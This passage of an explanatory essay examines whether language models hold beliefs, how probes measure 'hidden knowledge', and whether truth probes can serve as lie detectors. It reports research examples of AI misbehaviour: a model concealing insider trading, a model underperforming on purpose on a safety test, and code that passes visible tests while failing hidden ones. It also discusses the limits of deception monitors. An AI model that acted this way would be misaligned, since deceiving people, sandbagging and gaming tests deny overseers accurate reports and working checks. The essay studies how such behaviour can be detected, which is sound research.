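The atlas changes the score by almost 0.8, the novel by about 0.2, and the stakes by no more than 0.02. We would expect this pattern from a belief. The team should also check that the stakes affect the model at all, for example by counting how often it recommends confirming the location. If it does so more often for the ambulance, the stakes are affecting its behaviour without affecting the feature.

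Published experiments have tested only part of this. Slocum and colleagues found that facts implanted through training withstood doubt better than facts stated in the prompt. Anthropic's blog post on that research describes a Qwen model that learned from synthetic documents that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The model still gave 450°F after reasoning for nearly 1,000 tokens. The post suggests that training on documents can change a model's beliefs, while prompting does not really change them. Facts in a prompt do look like acceptances, since they are held for one conversation and easily dropped. But a belief should respond to evidence as well as survive challenges, and a claim that survived even good counterevidence would meet only the second condition. The experiments also did not vary the stakes.

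A score that changes between contexts does not prove acceptance either. Schouten and colleagues found that denying a premise changed the scores of the conclusions, but the model may have accepted the denial for the sake of argument or taken it as evidence. Some philosophers also think that people's beliefs are fragmented, so that a person can use a belief in one situation but not in another. For example, someone may easily drive to a friend's house but be unable to name the street. Friedman and Duede mention this possibility as a further difficulty for probing.

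Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers should begin with behaviour across many settings and use probes as a supplement. The objection is strong against existing datasets, which consist mostly of isolated statements with nothing at stake. It is less convincing against probes themselves, since a team can use a probe in an experiment like the one with the postcard and the ambulance. Friedman and Duede acknowledge that designing a suitable dataset would be a research task in itself.

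### The case for attributing beliefs

Functionalists hold that a state is a belief because of the role it plays, meaning what causes it and what it causes. A state can play this role in silicon as well as in a brain. Mendozza and Søgaard say that their results fit "minimal functionalism" and, if a framework of that kind is correct, support the view that language models have attitudes such as belief. Functionalism alone is not an answer to Friedman and Duede, because belief and acceptance have different roles. A version of functionalism so minimal that it leaves out evidence and stakes will count both as belief, and the disagreement will then be mostly about the word "belief".

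Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs if attributing beliefs and desires to it best explains what it does. Representationalists hold that a belief is an internal representation that plays a certain role in the system. Goldstein and Levinstein examine both views and argue that nearly every theory explains beliefs and desires by some combination of internal representations and dispositions to act. They consider the evidence for representations strong. Whether a model has the dispositions depends on whether its outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting goals, and they find its behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive.

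Freedman and Toni (2026) looked for this kind of stability in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*. They had models choose between pairs of options that differed in several graded attributes, and asked which attribute mattered most. A simple statistical model fitted to a language model's earlier choices could predict its later ones. An interpretationist can treat such regularity as evidence of beliefs and preferences without examining the model's internals. But this evidence concerns choices between artificial options, and a system could choose consistently without having any view about where Lyon is.

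Herrmann and Levinstein preferred internal evidence partly because the behaviour of language models was so limited. The systems they described only output text and had no long-term plans. Models that use software tools and carry out long tasks give an interpreter much more behaviour to interpret, so Friedman and Duede's recommendation has become easier to follow.

The best-known argument that language models cannot have beliefs is that they only predict the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system was trained to achieve with how it achieves it. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, yet people track the truth about many things. The reply removes one reason to deny that models have beliefs, but gives no reason to think that they do.

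### Knowledge that the answers do not show

Philosophers usually count a true belief as knowledge only if it is not true by luck. Machine learning researchers often say that a model "knows" something when a probe can recover the right answer from it, particularly if the model's own answer is wrong. The city team found such a gap on 200 statements, where its first probe was right 192 times and the model's direct answers were right 182 times. This difference alone does not show that the model knew ten more locations than its direct answers showed.

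Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) studied such gaps between probes and models' answers in *Cognitive Dissonance* because earlier researchers had taken them as signs that models lie. They distinguished three kinds of disagreement: confabulation, which involves uncertain answers; heterogeneity, where the probe is better on some questions and the model's answers are better on others; and deception, a term they use only when the model seems to hold one answer and give another. In many cases, the probes did better only because they were better calibrated on uncertain answers, not because they got more answers confidently right. In some cases, combining the probe with the model's own answers was more accurate than using either alone.

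A gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's can arise even when nothing is hidden. Suppose a model has learned little about whether Tiztoutine is in Niger, and tends to answer "yes" to questions like this. It gives "yes" a probability of 0.52, while the probe gives the statement a score of 0.48. With a cut-off at 0.5, the probe is right and the model is wrong, but both are close to guessing. The city team can test this explanation by using its training statements to choose a new cut-off for the model's answers. If that raises the model's accuracy to 95%, most of the gap came from the cut-off.

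Even "deception" in the sense used by Liu and colleagues does not amount to lying, because a confident disagreement shows only that two measurements differ. The later layers may have failed to use the information, or the prompt may have led the model to misread the question. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) argues that models can encode the direction of cause and effect while their yes/no answers fail to express it, which would involve no motive to deceive. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that models trained for forecasting can be accurate yet poorly calibrated, so their confidence can also be unreliable.

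Gekhman and colleagues gave hidden knowledge a precise definition in *Inside-Out* (2025). For each question, they compare correct answers with incorrect ones and calculate

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer)

K is the AUROC for a single question. It measures external knowledge when the scores come from the probabilities the model gives to the answers as text, and internal knowledge when they come from a probe of the model's internal computations. A model has hidden knowledge when K is higher with the internal scores than with the external ones.

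Suppose the question is which country Tiztoutine is in, with two correct answers, "Morocco" and "the Kingdom of Morocco", and three incorrect ones, "Niger", "Algeria" and "Mali". Pairing each correct answer with each incorrect one gives six pairs. The model assigns the highest probability to "Niger", followed by "Morocco", "Algeria" and "Mali", and the lowest to "the Kingdom of Morocco" because people rarely use that phrase. Only two pairs are in the right order, so external K is 0.33. A probe ranks "Morocco" first, then "Niger", then "the Kingdom of Morocco", which puts five pairs in the right order, so internal K is 0.83. Three of the four pairs that the external score counts as wrong involve "the Kingdom of Morocco", so much of the gap reflects wording. Researchers can reduce the problem by adjusting for answer length or by asking the model whether each answer is correct.

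In the three models that Gekhman and colleagues tested, internal knowledge exceeded external knowledge by a relative 40% on average, as a score of 0.70 exceeds one of 0.50. For some questions, the probe ranked every correct answer above every incorrect one, although the model never produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts. This is good evidence that models can recognise answers they cannot readily generate. Similarly, people who cannot recall a name may pick it out of a list at once. We would not call that concealment, and the word "hidden" is misleading if readers take it to mean that the model is withholding something.

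A model can also meet this definition without having knowledge in the philosophical sense. It might rank "Morocco" first because the town's name resembles other Moroccan names. It would then be right for a reason that could easily have led to a wrong answer, and K would still be 1. A paper that uses "knows" to mean a high K should define the word.

### From a truth probe to a lie detector

A lie involves a belief, an assertion that contradicts it, and, on most accounts, an intention to mislead. At best, a truth probe provides evidence about only the belief.

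| What a lie involves | Evidence from a truth probe | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker believes that p is false | A low score for p | Signs that the score reflects belief, such as coherence, use and a response to evidence |
| The speaker asserts p | None | A record of the model putting p forward as its own claim, and not as fiction or a quotation |
| The speaker intends to mislead | None | Signs that the falsehood serves a goal, such as honest answers when nobody would be misled |

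Some philosophers drop the third requirement, because people sometimes tell bald-faced lies that they expect nobody to believe. Even without that requirement, a low probe score is not enough to show that the model lied. If the city model writes "Paris is in Kenya" in a story, the probe may give the sentence a low score, but the model has not claimed that the sentence is true.

Many experiments on deception also leave out the intention to deceive. *Decodability is Not Causality* uses a setting called instructed deception, in which the prompt tells the model to answer incorrectly. The user who gave the instruction expects wrong answers, so the answers mislead nobody. The paper also tests a probe on computer programs that contain ready-made answers to the visible tests and fail hidden ones. Such a program can mislead people without stating anything false, so there may be no statement for a truth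 probe to score.

It can also be unclear whether a model is lying when it gives a false account of how it works. Suppose a model screens job applicants and its explanation names experience as the main factor, when its choices depended on age. The explanation is false, but it is a lie only if the model represents the real reason and gives another one. The model may have no information about how it made the choice. Herrmann and Levinstein give a similar example as a reason to measure beliefs.

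Levinstein and Herrmann concluded in 2023 that there was still no lie detector for language models, and argued that methods like the ones they tested would probably fail for conceptual reasons even if models do have beliefs. Later work has mostly avoided the problem of belief by training probes directly on deceptive behaviour. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used one training set that contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to deceive, and another made of simple role-playing scenarios. They tested the probes on more realistic cases, such as Llama-3.3-70B concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a safety test. The AUROCs were between 0.96 and 0.999. At a cut-off that falsely flagged 1% of ordinary conversations, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses.

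These results support the claim that the score separates deceptive from honest responses in these scenarios. They do not show what the probe detects, which could be a conflict between belief and assertion, or the presence of an instruction or temptation to deceive. The difference may not matter for a monitoring system if it flags the right responses. The probe's usefulness depends on how common deception is. If 100 out of 100,000 responses are deceptive, the probe will catch 95 to 99 of them and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 9% of its alarms will be correct. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues considered the performance insufficient for a robust defence.

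Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on truth did little better than chance on answers that flattered the user. A probe whose training included such answers did well on them, but it could have learned signs of flattery that other kinds of lies would lack. Anyone who claims to have a general lie detector therefore needs to test it on kinds of deception it was not trained on.

A detector may also stop working when developers train the model further. *A necessity check for linear safety probes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a warning from the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, a document describing the model's testing. According to the card, the effects of individual features often changed during post-training, the later stages that shape how a model behaves. This made it difficult to attribute a change in behaviour to a feature becoming more or less active. The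 warning is about features in general, but it applies to truth-like features too. A team that has shown what a feature does in one version of a model has to repeat the experiment on the next version before using the feature to judge whether that version is honest.

### What the city team can say about belief

Suppose the team scores 500 pairs of city statements joined by "and", and 88% of the scores are within 0.05 of the limits that the single statements impose. Coherence is then reasonable, though the probe may be responsible for some of the failures. Accuracy is high. Uniformity extends to chemical elements and animals but has not been shown for sums. In the atlas and ambulance experiment, the scores followed the evidence and hardly changed with the stakes. The evidence for use is weakest, because changing the feature affected how the model judged and corrected statements but not which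 currency it named.

The team can claim that, if training rewarded correct answers, the model has a partly belief-like representation of where real cities are, which responds to evidence and affects how the model judges and corrects statements. The team has no good evidence yet that the model reasons from this representation, knows more locations than its answers show, or lies about any of them.
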